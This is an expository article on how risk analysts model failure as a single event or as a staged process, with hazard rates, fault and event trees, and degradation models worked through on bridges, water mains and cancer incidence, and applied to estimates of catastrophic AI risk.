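# Gradual and sudden onset in estimates of catastrophic AI risk

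## Failure as an event and failure as a process

Risk analysts model failure either as a single event or as a progressive process. In a single-event model, failure happens at one instant, with some probability or at some rate, and nothing before that instant counts as failure. A progressive failure model follows a system through intermediate states, each with its own rate of worsening, harm and chance of repair. Engineers use both. The difference also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because many estimates of catastrophic AI risk consist of one probability that a catastrophe happens by some date. "Catastrophe" here means harm on a very large scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples.

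### What a risk estimate contains

Writers on AI risk still use a definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They argued that analysing a risk means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can give the same product. They preferred a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

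An estimate must also specify a time period. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) defines risk, in its simplest form, as the probability that a system fails within a given time frame. A 10 percent chance of collapse is more alarming over the next year than over a century.

Each line in such a list is a category. Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break", covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. "AI catastrophe" is a far wider category, and a single probability for it combines quick and slow versions.

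A hazard is a source of possible harm, which is different from a risk. Kaplan and Garrick use the ocean as an example of a hazard and note that crossing it is riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. They also count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

Suppose a steel girder under a road bridge has a small crack beside a weld. The crack is a hazard, and every heavy lorry lengthens it a little, though nobody sees it for years. The girder passes through stages, which are intermediate states between normal operation and final failure. At first it is cracked but still strong, and later it is so badly cracked that one heavy load could break it. The crack length at which it breaks is a threshold, the level of accumulated damage at which a system changes state or fails. The threshold also depends on the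 traffic. As Paté-Cornell puts it, systems fail when the load on them exceeds their capacity, so a crack that is harmless under cars may break the girder under a loaded lorry.

Two further terms describe how the danger is spread over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet. (It has nothing to do with "hazard" in the sense above, though the words are unfortunately alike.) The survival curve gives the probability, as a function of time, that failure has not yet happened. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA, derive the link between the two. With λ(t) for the hazard rate and S(t) for the survival curve,

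S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx).

The larger the sum of the hazard rate from the start to time t, the smaller the chance of having survived to t.

A hypothetical example illustrates the formula. One girder has a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, so its chance of lasting 30 years is exp(−0.3), or about 74 percent. A second girder's hazard rate rises steadily from zero to 2 percent a year by year 30, which gives it the same chance of lasting 30 years. But the first girder has a 9.5 percent chance of failing in the first ten years, compared with 3.3 percent for the second. Someone given only the 30-year figure could not tell which girder it described.

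Real hazard rates often fall at first, as manufacturing faults cause early failures, then stay flat, and finally rise with wear. Engineers call this shape the bathtub curve. It can span minutes as well as years. In Stamatelatos and colleagues' plot of the Space Shuttle's ascent, the hazard rate of the solid rocket boosters follows a bathtub-like curve over about two minutes, while that of the main engines is flat.

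### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers estimate the probability of a failure that has seldom or never happened by breaking it into smaller events for which they have data. The two standard diagrams for this are the fault tree and the event tree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, because an early calculation for the Apollo programme had given a very low probability of success.

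In a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from an unwanted outcome, the "top event", to its immediate causes. An AND gate joins the causes if all of them must occur together, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at events whose probabilities can be estimated.

Take a year in which the girder's crack reaches a dangerous length. The top event is "the girder breaks this year". Two things must both happen: the crack goes unrepaired, AND an overweight lorry crosses. The crack goes unrepaired if the inspector overlooks it OR the office loses the report. Give these last two events probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and the lorry 0.05, and assume that all three are independent:

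- OR: 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.28
- AND: 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014

The girder has a 1.4 percent chance of breaking. The subtraction in the OR line avoids double counting the cases in which both lapses occur. Analysts often drop it when the probabilities are small, because leaving it out overestimates the risk only slightly. The tree also shows the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the failure, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Here, each one consists of the lorry and one of the two lapses. If a cut set contains only one event, that event alone can make the whole system fail.

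The AND line is accurate only if the events are independent. If the agency that lost its inspectors to a budget cut has also stopped weighing lorries, the second probability must be the chance of an overweight lorry given that the crack went unrepaired, which may be well above 0.05.

Every event in a fault tree either happens or does not. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe this as intrinsic to fault trees, and they concede that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are hard to model because they vary continuously. The length of a crack also varies continuously, so the analyst has to choose a length at which the crack counts as dangerous. If that threshold is 40 millimetres, a crack of 39 millimetres counts as safe and one of 41 as dangerous.

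This approach is sensible because everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, while people can disagree about whether an aircraft that flies slightly slower than its designers hoped is a success. Still, the handbook's example of a drive to work shows how much choice is involved in deciding which failures are tolerable. Its scale of failure runs from minor annoyances through a late arrival and a damaged car up to death. The handbook places the "maximum tolerable failure" at an accident that damages the car and causes a considerable delay but no injury, and it describes this choice only as "perhaps reasonable".

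The classical fault tree also ignores the order of events. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) lists this limitation alongside the use of two-valued events. Suppose that the overweight lorry crosses in March and the crack becomes dangerous only in June. Both happen within the year, so the arithmetic above counts a failure, even though the girder still stands. As partial remedies, engineers can use probabilities that rise as parts age and special gates for events that must occur in a certain order. But raising the probabilities each year doesn't change the tree's logic, in which every event is still either true or false.

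An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, according to whether that safeguard works. If the girder breaks, there is a 0.9 probability that the neighbouring girders hold the road up and the bridge only sags. If they fail, there is a 0.5 probability that a sensor closes the road before the deck falls. Multiplying along each path gives 0.9 for a sagging bridge, 0.05 for a collapse with the road empty and 0.05 for a collapse with traffic on it. Multiplying the last figure by 0.014, the fault tree's probability that the girder breaks during the year, gives a 0.0007 probability that the girder breaks that year and the deck falls with traffic on it.

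Event trees are a little more flexible because a branching point can have more than two outcomes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* mentions a control valve that works at 100, 20 or 0 percent. The neighbouring girders could likewise carry all, some or none of the load.

An event tree shows the order of steps, which the analyst fixes in advance, but usually not the time between them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* lists the fixed order as one limitation of conventional trees. Another is that they do not explicitly capture the effects of timing, which also makes it awkward to model a system that moves back and forth between states. In the bridge example, the girders give way before the sensor acts, but the diagram doesn't show whether seconds or weeks pass in between. That time is reflected only in the figure of 0.5, which should be close to 1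 if the deck took a week to fall.

Researchers have begun to draw fault trees and event trees for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a fault tree whose top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with convincing fake media and a failure of human oversight among the causes. Its event tree begins with the release of a model that can devise sophisticated phishing schemes. The tree then branches, yes or no, on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack and whether critical infrastructure is compromised, with outcomes ranging from minor disruption to widespread power failure. Both trees are illustrations without numbers, so it would be unfair to read too much into them. But their yes-or-no events leave out degree and duration. An election can be somewhat destabilised,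 and it matters greatly to defenders whether a phishing attack takes an hour or a year.

A more basic difficulty is that the classical methods assume analysts can name in advance the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is a poor fit for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended surroundings. Kaplan and Garrick had answered a similar complaint about reactors by adding one line to the list of scenarios, with its own probability, to cover all those not yet thought of. This makes the list logically complete, but it doesn't specify what sort of failures the extra line contains, including whether they are fast or slow.

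### Four meanings of "gradual"

People who call a catastrophe gradual may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean a slow, hidden build-up before a sudden collapse. The cracked girder, for example, loses capacity for years but does no harm until it breaks. For AI, Chin describes a gradual loss of control in which lesser disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

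Or they may mean that the harm itself builds up over time, as when a leaking tank slowly poisons a well. By any given day some damage has already been done, even if no collapse ever follows. Chin's example is the carbon emissions of energy-intensive AI data centres, where no single event triggers the harm.

Sometimes "gradual" means only that the path to catastrophe has many causal steps, which may take only minutes. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, a very large sell order and subsequent selling by high-frequency trading algorithms wiped almost $1 trillion off US shares, which fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a catastrophe happens. Chin draws a step-by-step pathway even for a sudden loss of control, in which an AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and acts against them.

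Finally, the danger may grow slowly and end in a sudden failure without anything wearing out. For example, a sound bridge may suddenly collapse if the lorries crossing it get heavier every year. Chin reports an expectation that AI-driven biotechnology may make biological weapons cheaper and easier to develop over a decade, though releasing one takes only a moment.

This last case calls for different measurements from the hidden build-up, though the two are easy to confuse because in both, years of apparent calm end abruptly. An inspector who looks closely enough at the cracked girder will find the flaw, but would have to weigh the lorries on the sound bridge because it has no flaw to find.

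One catastrophe can also be gradual in several senses at once. The Flash Crash lasted minutes, but the shift to automated trading that made it possible took years, which is why Chin offers it as a precedent for *gradual* loss of control. Much writing on AI distinguishes only between decisive and accumulative catastrophe, which does not by itself show which of the four meanings applies.

### What a single event might leave out

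Does treating failure as one event understate the risk? That depends on what one compares, and there are at least three candidates.

The most familiar measure is the probability of final failure by a given date, which is one minus the height of the survival curve at that date. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at, say, 5 percent is estimating this probability. The comparison here is between that 5 percent and the figure that a model with stages would give for the same outcome and date.

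Total expected harm adds up the damage done at every stage, weighted by its probability, including in cases where the final failure never comes. A bridge that spends two years under a weight limit, forcing lorries to take long detours, harms its town even if it never falls. Kaplan and Garrick's warning about averages also applies to this sum, because many small harms and one enormous one can produce the same total.

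The remaining candidate is the chance of stopping the failure once it has begun. This depends on how long each stage lasts, how visible the damage is by then and how quickly anyone can act. For the girder, it is the chance that an inspector finds the crack and a crew repairs it before a lorry breaks the girder.

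## When a single-event model gives the wrong number

The simplest single-event model contains one number, a hazard rate that never changes. Call it r. The integral in the formula for the survival curve is then simply rt, so S(t) = exp(−rt), and the probability of failure by time t is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−rt).

The average time to failure is 1/r. After forty years of service, a system that follows this formula has the same chance of surviving the next year as it had when new. The exponential is the only lifetime distribution with a constant hazard rate, according to *Exponential*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. The formula suits failures with an outside trigger that arrives at a steady rate, such as cosmic rays, and the flat middle of the bathtub curve.

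Engineers have used constant failure rates well beyond those cases. According to the National Academies, the 1965 revision of MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook for predicting the reliability of electronics, gave every monolithic integrated circuit the same constant rate of 0.4 failures per million hours. That rate implies a mean life of about 285 years for a type of device that was less than ten years old. It could only have come from observing many chips for a small part of their lives, so it predicts later failures correctly only if chips do not wear out.

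### Three stages in a row

Now suppose that failure takes several steps. A buried water main is corroded but watertight at first, then seeps, then leaks badly, and finally bursts, with no repairs along the way. It leaves each of the first three stages at a rate of 0.1 a year, so it spends an average of ten years in each and bursts after an average of 30 years. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate of AI risk.

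With λ for the rate of leaving a stage, the chance that the main is still watertight at time t is exp(−λt). To be seeping at time t, it must have begun to seep at some earlier moment s and gone no further since. The probability density for this is λ exp(−λs) × exp(−λ(t − s)), which comes to λ exp(−λt) whatever s is. Adding up over all moments from 0 to t gives λt exp(−λt). The same reasoning gives exp(−λt) × (λt)²/2 for a main that is leaking badly. A main in any of these conditions has not yet burst, so

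S(t) = exp(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2].

With n stages, the bracket has n terms, ending in (λt)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!. The resulting formula is the survival curve of the Erlang distribution, which reduces to the constant-rate model when n = 1.

A main can burst only once it is leaking badly. Its hazard rate is therefore λ times the share of surviving mains that are in that condition:

h(t) = λ × [(λt)²/2] / [1 + λt + (λt)²/2].

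The hazard rate is zero for a new main, 2 percent a year at year 10 and 5.3 percent at year 30, and it keeps rising towards 10 percent. It rises even though the rate of leaving each stage is constant, because a growing share of the surviving mains has reached the last stage.

A constant-rate model with the same mean life has r = 1/30, or 3.3 percent a year. The two models give these probabilities of a burst:

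| By year | Three stages | Constant rate, same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 28.3% |
| 30 | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| 60 | 93.8% | 86.5% |

The constant-rate model overstates the risk until about year 36 and understates it afterwards. For the first year, it gives a risk of 3.3 percent, while the staged model gives roughly 1 in 6,500. A water company that wanted to replace its mains before 5 percent of them had burst would have to act after a year and a half under the constant-rate model, but could wait about eight years under the staged one.

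Real systems may skip stages, start halfway along, branch or move back. The family of phase-type distributions covers all of these cases. *Phase-type frailty models* (2021) defines one as the distribution of the time a process takes to reach a final state it cannot leave, while it jumps at fixed rates among a finite number of temporary states. A vector π holds the probability of starting in each temporary state, and a matrix T holds the rates of moving between them. The survival curve is π exp(Tt)e, where e is a column of ones. For the water main, T has −0.1 along its diagonal, 0.1 just above it and zeros elsewhere.

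### Ten quiet years

The comparison so far assumes that the analyst knows the mean life. Usually the analyst has only a record, often a short one. Suppose a company laid many of these mains at the same time, and its records for the first ten years list only bursts, which affected 8 percent of the mains. The constant rate that reproduces this is −ln(0.9197)/10, or 0.0084 a year, which implies a mean life of about 120 years instead of 30. The constant-rate model predicts that 15 percent of the surviving mains will burst between years 10 and 30, while the staged model predicts 54 percent.

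The company's records are accurate, but they omit the condition of the mains that have not burst. At year 10, 40 percent of the surviving mains are still watertight, 40 percent are seeping and 20 percent are leaking badly. Over the next twenty years, 32 percent of the watertight mains will burst, along with 59 percent of the seeping ones and 86 percent of those leaking badly. The weighted average is the 54 percent above. Few mains burst in the first decade because few had time to reach the last stage. A smaller company with ten such mains would have a 43 percent chance of seeing no bursts in ten years, and could easily take this as evidence of a safe design.

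Buyers of military equipment faced the same problem in the 1960s. A US Department of Defense handbook described tests that assumed a constant hazard rate. The tester ran a batch of items, stopped after a certain number of failures, and divided the total running time by the number of failures to estimate the mean life. Barlow and Proschan (1966), in *Exponential Life Test Procedures when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate*, proved that this estimate is too high on average if the hazard rate rises and the test stops early, and too low if the hazard rate falls. In one case they cite, the test used 28 items, stopped after 14 failures and had a target mean life of 1,000 hours. Items with a considerably shorter mean life had a high probability of passing.

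A test that stops early therefore favours the seller of goods that wear out. Barlow and Proschan note that, to protect the buyer, the test must run past the mean life the seller promises. But they found that tests of an early percentile, such as the age by which 1 percent of items have failed, tend to protect the buyer. The same false assumption makes the estimate too optimistic when the tester extrapolates from early failures to the mean, and too pessimistic when the tester works back from later failures to the earliest ones.

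### Reading stages from a curve

A long enough record shows the hazard rate rising, and the steepness of the rise gives some evidence of the number of stages. While λt is small, the hazard rate of a process with n stages grows roughly with age to the power n − 1, so the hazard rate of the three-stage water main grows roughly with the square of its age.

The classic use of this clue is in cancer research. *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) plotted the logarithm of death rates from common cancers in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951 against the logarithm of age, from 25 to 74. On such a plot, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the power. For cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the slopes were between about 5 and 6.5. A slope of 6 means that doubling a person's age multiplies the death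 rate by 64. If each change in a cell is rare and happens at a constant rate, it also means that a cell goes through seven changes before it becomes a cancer.

Cancers of the lung, breast, prostate and several other organs did not follow the straight line. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes whose strength varies, such as hormones over a lifetime or smoking from one generation to the next. They worked out that extra exposure to whatever causes the earliest change does most harm in youth, because the altered cells then have decades to go through the remaining changes. Only present exposure matters for the final change. A model with stages can therefore explain why the same exposure has different effects at different ages, while a constant hazard rate cannot.

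Armitage and Doll were cautious about the number seven, because fewer stages would give the same slope if the rate of one of them increased with age. Death rates from coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer climb in a similar way, and they found it hard to believe that these diseases and cancer all share one mechanism. Three years later, in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (1957), they offered an account of the same age pattern with only two stages. The straight line also stops fitting in old age. *Profound synchrony of age-specific incidence rates and tumor suppression* puts the peak of adult cancer incidence at around 80, after which incidence falls, whereas a power law keeps rising.

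The inference seems to have failed for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Several groups had seen a nearly straight line in plots of this kind and concluded that ALS, too, develops in a fixed number of steps. In *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Foffani, Urso and colleagues (2026) compared the power law with an exponential curve, in which incidence grows by the same percentage with each year of age. Researchers generally associate exponential growth with continuous damage. The exponential curve fitted better in all three of their datasets, with moderate to extreme Bayesian evidence, while the power law fitted Armitage and Doll's cancer data better.

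Exponential and power-law curves are very hard to tell apart by eye. Foffani and colleagues generated perfectly exponential data for ages 27 to 57 and fitted a power law to them. The fit scored 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The good fits in the earlier ALS studies were therefore weak evidence that the disease develops in steps, and even a perfect fit would not have proved it, since other processes can also produce a power law.

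Comparing cases that start from different points is a better test because it gives information about the stages themselves, which a single curve of failures against time does not contain. *Cancer Evolution* cites work on retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, that explained the different incidence of its hereditary and non-hereditary forms by two mutations. Children with the hereditary form are born with one of the two, so they have one fewer stage to go through.

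### Harm before the final failure

Bursts are not the only damage that water mains do. Suppose that a seeping main causes 1 unit of harm a year, a badly leaking one 3 units a year, and a burst 100 units at once. Over its first 30 years a main spends 8.0 years seeping and 5.8 years leaking badly, on average. The expected harm over that period is:

- before the burst: (8.0 × 1) + (5.8 × 3) ≈ 25 units
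- from the burst: 0.577 × 100 ≈ 58 units

The total is about 83 units. A model that counts only bursts misses 25 of them, even if its probability of a burst is exactly right. About 11 of those 25 come from mains that have not burst by year 30, so no inquiry into past bursts would find them.

A single-event model misses a larger share of the harm over short periods. In the first ten years the expected harm is 13 units, of which 5, or about 38%, come before any burst. Over 30 years the share is 30%. The share also depends on how much harm a burst does. If a burst did 10,000 units of harm, the leaks would add less than half a percent to the 30-year total. Someone concerned with human extinction who thinks it vastly worse than anything that might lead up to it could therefore leave out the earlier harms without changing the total much. This is less obvious for catastrophes on the scale of several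 million deaths, because harm of a comparable size could build up beforehand.

With the constant rate of 1/30, the expected harm from bursts over 30 years is 63 units, 20 too low. Over the first ten years, the same model gives 28 units, while the staged model gives 13. The single-event model has too many early bursts, which raises its total, and no leaks, which lowers it. These errors happen to cancel at about year 20, when both models give close to 48 units. Agreement on total harm at one date therefore does not show that a single-event model describes the process correctly.

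### Conditions for the pattern

The same pattern can appear beyond water mains, wherever the hazard rate rises over time, whether or not failure happens in stages. The survival curve depends only on the running total of the hazard rate. On a graph of that total against time, a constant rate gives a straight line from the origin, and a rising rate gives a curve from the origin that bends upwards. If the line starts out above the curve, the curve crosses it once and then stays above it. The constant rate overstates the probability of failure before the crossing and understates it afterwards. The argument also holds under a weaker condition that Barlow and Proschan consider, in which only the average hazard rate since the start has to rise.

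The year when the two lines cross depends on how the analyst chose the constant rate. If the rate matches the water main's mean life, the lines cross at year 36. If it matches the 30-year probability, they cross at year 30. If it matches the ten-year record, they cross at year 10, and every forecast after that is too low. So critics who say single-event models overestimate risk and critics who say they underestimate it can both be right about the same system.

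If the hazard rate rises over time, the chance of surviving to any date before the mean is at least as high as a constant rate with the same mean implies. *Extreme-case Range Value-at-Risk under Increasing Failure Rate* (Su, Hu and Zou, 2025) takes this result from work of the 1960s. Barlow and Proschan use the related fact that the two survival curves cross after the mean. The constant rate underestimates the chance of failure only after that crossing. If a town replaces all its mains at year 30, or some other outcome ends the process, before the curves cross, the constant rate is too pessimistic throughout.

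Many staged models satisfy the condition. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) restates a 1963 theorem that if two independent lifetimes each have a hazard rate that never falls, their sum does too. Adding one stage at a time extends this result to any chain of such stages that follow a fixed order and have independent durations, even if some stages are longer than others.

But the effect can be very small when one slow stage is followed by quick ones, because the process is then almost a single event. Suppose the watertight stage lasts 28 years on average and the other two last a year each. The mean life is still 30 years, but the probability of a burst by year 10 is 25 percent, much closer to the constant-rate model's 28 percent than to the 8 percent for three equal stages. If the stages are equal, a main that is already leaking badly when the company starts its records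 has only one stage left, which lasts ten years on average, so a constant-rate model with a rate of 0.1 a year is exactly right for it.

The pattern reverses when the hazard rate falls. A constant rate with the same mean then understates early failures and overstates late ones. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, show how the starting point can cause this. In their example, a system can improve or worsen through five ordered states, with failure below the lowest. The hazard rate rises if the system starts in the top state, rises and then falls if it starts in the middle, and falls from the outset if it starts at the bottom. They suggest that this may explain why the death rate after a heart attack is very high at first and then drops sharply, since patients start in the state next to death and the survivors soon move away from it.

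A falling rate can also come from frailty, meaning unobserved differences between systems. The weakest systems fail first, so the survivors look safer as a group even if each one is getting worse. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the number of stages alone whether a constant rate is too high or too low at a given date. The analyst also needs to know how far along the systems were when the record began and how much they differ.

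All these errors come from holding the rate constant, but a single-event model can use a rate that varies over time. Putting the water main's h(t) into the formula for the survival curve gives exactly the three-stage column of the table. NIST describes a cruder method that divides time into weeks or months, gives each its own constant rate, and comes close to the same result. If the question is only the probability of final failure by some date, a single-event model with the right varying rate gives the exact answer.

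At least one recent model of AI catastrophe, in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a single event. In the scenario without regulation, the hazard rate climbs from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month over 18 months. The scenario ends with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer as an estimate. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes after about month 15, when the probability of catastrophe has reached about 29 percent. A constant rate that ended at the same 75 percent would already have reached about 69 percent by then.

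However, the analyst still has to specify how the hazard rate changes over time, and a short record does little to show this. For the mains, the analyst would have to know after ten quiet years that the hazard rate was about to rise from 2 percent a year to more than 5 percent. In Gan's scenario, the rise comes from an assumption about how danger grows with AI capability.

A varying rate also gives the same forecast for every main of the same age. At year 10, that forecast is a 54 percent chance of bursting within twenty years. An engineer who listens for leaks can forecast more accurately, because the chance is 32 percent for a main that is still watertight and 86 percent for one that is leaking badly. The engineer also knows which mains are wasting water now and which to repair first. Someone with only the survival curve could not work out either.

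## Modelling wear and accumulated damage

An engineer who finds corrosion in a water main can't forecast failure without a model of how the damage grows. Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen (2007), in *Maintenance Optimization*, recommend modelling deterioration wherever possible, because failure records are usually too sparse to rely on alone. Such a model can represent damage as a grade, a continuous quantity or a series of shocks.

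### Damage in grades

A multi-state Markov model sorts damage into a few states and assigns a rate to each possible move between them. *Comparing Homogeneous And Inhomogeneous Time Markov Chains For Modelling Degradation* (2024) describes one for sewer pipes. Inspectors grade damage from 1 to 5, and the model adds a sixth state for functional failure. Pipes move only to worse states and can fail from any grade.

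Write q_ij for the rate of moving from state i to state j, and p_j(t) for the probability of being in state j at time t. Then

dp_j/dt = Σ_{i≠j} p_i q_ij − p_j Σ_{k≠j} q_jk.

The first sum is the flow into state j and the second is the flow out. No pipe leaves the failure state, so the probability that a pipe is in that state at time t is the probability that it has failed by then. The three-stage water main is a special case with one way forward from each stage.

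In a Markov model, the future depends only on the present state. If the rates are constant, a pipe that has spent ten years in grade 3 has the same prospects as one that reached grade 3 yesterday, which is implausible for corrosion. Letting the rates change with the pipe's age avoids this but adds parameters to estimate. More detail does not always help. *Deterioration modeling of sewer pipes via discrete-time Markov chains* (Jimenez-Roa, 2023) used Dutch records of pipes built since the 1920s to compare two chains that move in fixed time steps, a simple one and one that allowed extra transitions, and found no substantial difference.

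### Damage on a continuous scale

Grades lose information, since a pipe that has just entered grade 3 has the same grade as one about to leave it. The alternative is to treat damage as a number, X(t), and count the system as failed when X(t) first reaches a threshold D. Engineers call that moment the first passage time.

Suppose a main bursts once its wall has lost 10 millimetres. Corrosion removes 1 millimetre a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. (These numbers are invented.) One way to describe the loss is a Wiener process, which adds random noise to a steady trend:

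X(t) = μt + σW(t).

Here μ is the average rate, σ sets the size of the noise, and W(t) is a random path whose changes over any period follow a normal distribution with a variance equal to the length of the period. The first passage time then has what statisticians call an inverse Gaussian distribution. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of failure by time t is

F(t) = Φ((μt − D)/(σ√t)) + exp(2μD/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + D)/(σ√t)).

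The first term is the chance that the damage is above the threshold at time t. The second is the chance that it crossed the threshold earlier and has since dropped back below it.

But a corroded wall does not grow back. In a gamma process every change is an increase, which is why it suits damage that cannot heal. The damage added over a period of length t follows a gamma distribution with shape αt and scale β. A path that never falls is above the threshold at time t if and only if it has crossed by then, so one term is enough:

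F(t) = Γ(αt, D/β) / Γ(αt),

where the numerator is the upper incomplete gamma function. Setting α to 1 a year and β to 1 millimetre gives the average and spread assumed above. For whole years the formula reduces to a short sum. By year 5, for example, the probability of a burst is

e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10 + 10²/2 + 10³/6 + 10⁴/24) = 0.029.

| By year | Gamma process | Wiener process |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
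| 10 | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| 15 | 91.7% | 92.8% |

At year 10, about 6 of the Wiener model's 56 percentage points come from mains that lost 10 millimetres of wall and then regained some. Such paths make no sense for corrosion, though they may be realistic for quantities that can recover. According to van Noortwijk's *A survey of the application of gamma processes in maintenance* (2009), reliability engineers have used the gamma process since 1975.

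A damage variable becomes useful when someone measures it, which is the basic idea of remaining-life prediction. Under the gamma process, a main known only to have survived five years has a 44 percent chance of bursting in the next five. That chance falls to 17 percent if an inspector finds that the wall has lost 3 millimetres, and rises to 82 percent if it has lost 7.

Clark, Min and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* that the forecast also depends heavily on the threshold. If the main bursts at 8 millimetres instead of 10, its risk of bursting in the first five years rises from 3 to 10 percent. For many products the threshold is a convention. In one of their examples, a laser "fails" when it needs 10 percent more current to give the same light.

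### Damage from separate blows

Pressure surges can damage a main in separate blows. If the blows arrive at random at a steady rate ν, the number by time t follows a Poisson distribution. Esary and Marshall (1973), in *Shock Models and Wear Processes*, related the lifetime of a device to its chances of surviving any given number of blows. With Q_k for the probability of surviving the first k,

S(t) = Σ_{k≥0} exp(−νt) × [(νt)ᵏ/k!] × Q_k.

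If every blow has the same 10 percent chance of bursting the main, regardless of earlier blows, then Q_k is 0.9ᵏ and the sum is exp(−0.1νt), which is the constant-rate model again. If the main always survives two blows and bursts at the third, the sum is the three-stage formula. If the blows remove random amounts of wall, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, then Q_k is the probability that Y₁ + … + Y_k is still below D.

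Cha and Finkelstein (2009), in *On a terminating shock process with independent wear increments*, distinguish extreme shock models, which usually consider only the current shock, from cumulative ones, which also add up the earlier shocks. The distinction affects whether a constant rate is a good approximation. Esary and Marshall showed that if each shock a device survives makes it more likely to fail at the next one, its hazard rate rises over time. Two systems can therefore suffer shocks equally often while only the one that accumulates damage becomes more dangerous with age.

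*Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold* (2010) covers the case where earlier blows can also move the threshold. Other models combine blows with steady wear. In *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026), a unit has several performance measures and fails as soon as any of them reaches its own threshold. The difference between blows and wear is partly one of scale. *The duration of load effect in lumber as stochastic degradation* (2017) derives the gamma process as the limit of a shock model as the blows become more frequent and smaller.

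### When physics supplies the rate

In all these models the analyst has to estimate the rate of damage from data. For metal fatigue, physics supplies a formula for it. Under Paris's law, a crack of length a grows with each cycle of loading by

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ, with ΔK = Δσ√(πa).

N is the number of load cycles, Δσ is the stress range in each cycle, and C and m are material constants. The expression for ΔK is a common simple form, and parts with other shapes need other versions. Longer cracks concentrate more stress at their tips and so grow faster.

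If m = 3, a crack that starts at 9 millimetres and becomes critical at 30 spends 65 percent of its life growing from 9 to 18 millimetres and the other 35 percent growing the last 12. The law also gives the effect of a change in load. If the lorries crossing the girder produce 10 percent more stress, the crack grows a third faster, since 1.1³ is 1.33. A gamma process fitted to last year's traffic could not have given that figure.

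The constants still have to come from tests. Clark and colleagues fitted the law to repeated measurements of aluminium specimens whose cracks all started at a half-length of 9 millimetres. They gave each specimen its own two constants, drawn from a shared distribution, because nominally identical pieces crack at different speeds. The curves fitted reasonably well, and they used them to estimate how many cycles the crack in a new specimen would take to reach 30 millimetres.

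### Fitting the models

Inspection data usually consist of repeated measurements of the same units. For a Wiener or gamma process, the analyst calculates how probable each change in damage between successive inspections is under given parameters, then multiplies the results. The best estimates are the parameters that make this product largest. Graded inspections need more care, because an inspector sees the unit's grade on the day of the visit, not the date the unit reached it.

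Measurements of this kind allow forecasts before anything has failed, but they often don't determine which model to use. Clark and colleagues fitted a Wiener, a gamma and an inverse Gaussian process to the same data and found no clear evidence favouring any of them. Some engineers have used opinion where measurements are missing. In *A comparison of models for measurable deterioration*, Nicolai, Dekker and van Noortwijk (2006) fitted models of the coating on steel structures to expert judgement in one case and to inspection results in another.

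Products that last for decades need tests that wear them out faster than normal use does. Clark and colleagues describe an amplifier circuit designed to run at 80°C, which testers ran at 150, 195 and 237°C for about six months. The testers then extrapolated the results to 80°C with a standard formula for how temperature affects reaction rates. The accuracy of the forecast depends on how well that formula holds outside the tested range.

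A run-to-failure test follows each unit until it fails, so it also shows how much damage the unit had at that point. Run-to-failure records are scarce. Ramasso and Saxena explained in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (2014) that field data often show a growing fault but seldom follow it to failure, and that owners often cannot share the data they have.

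### A benchmark for remaining life

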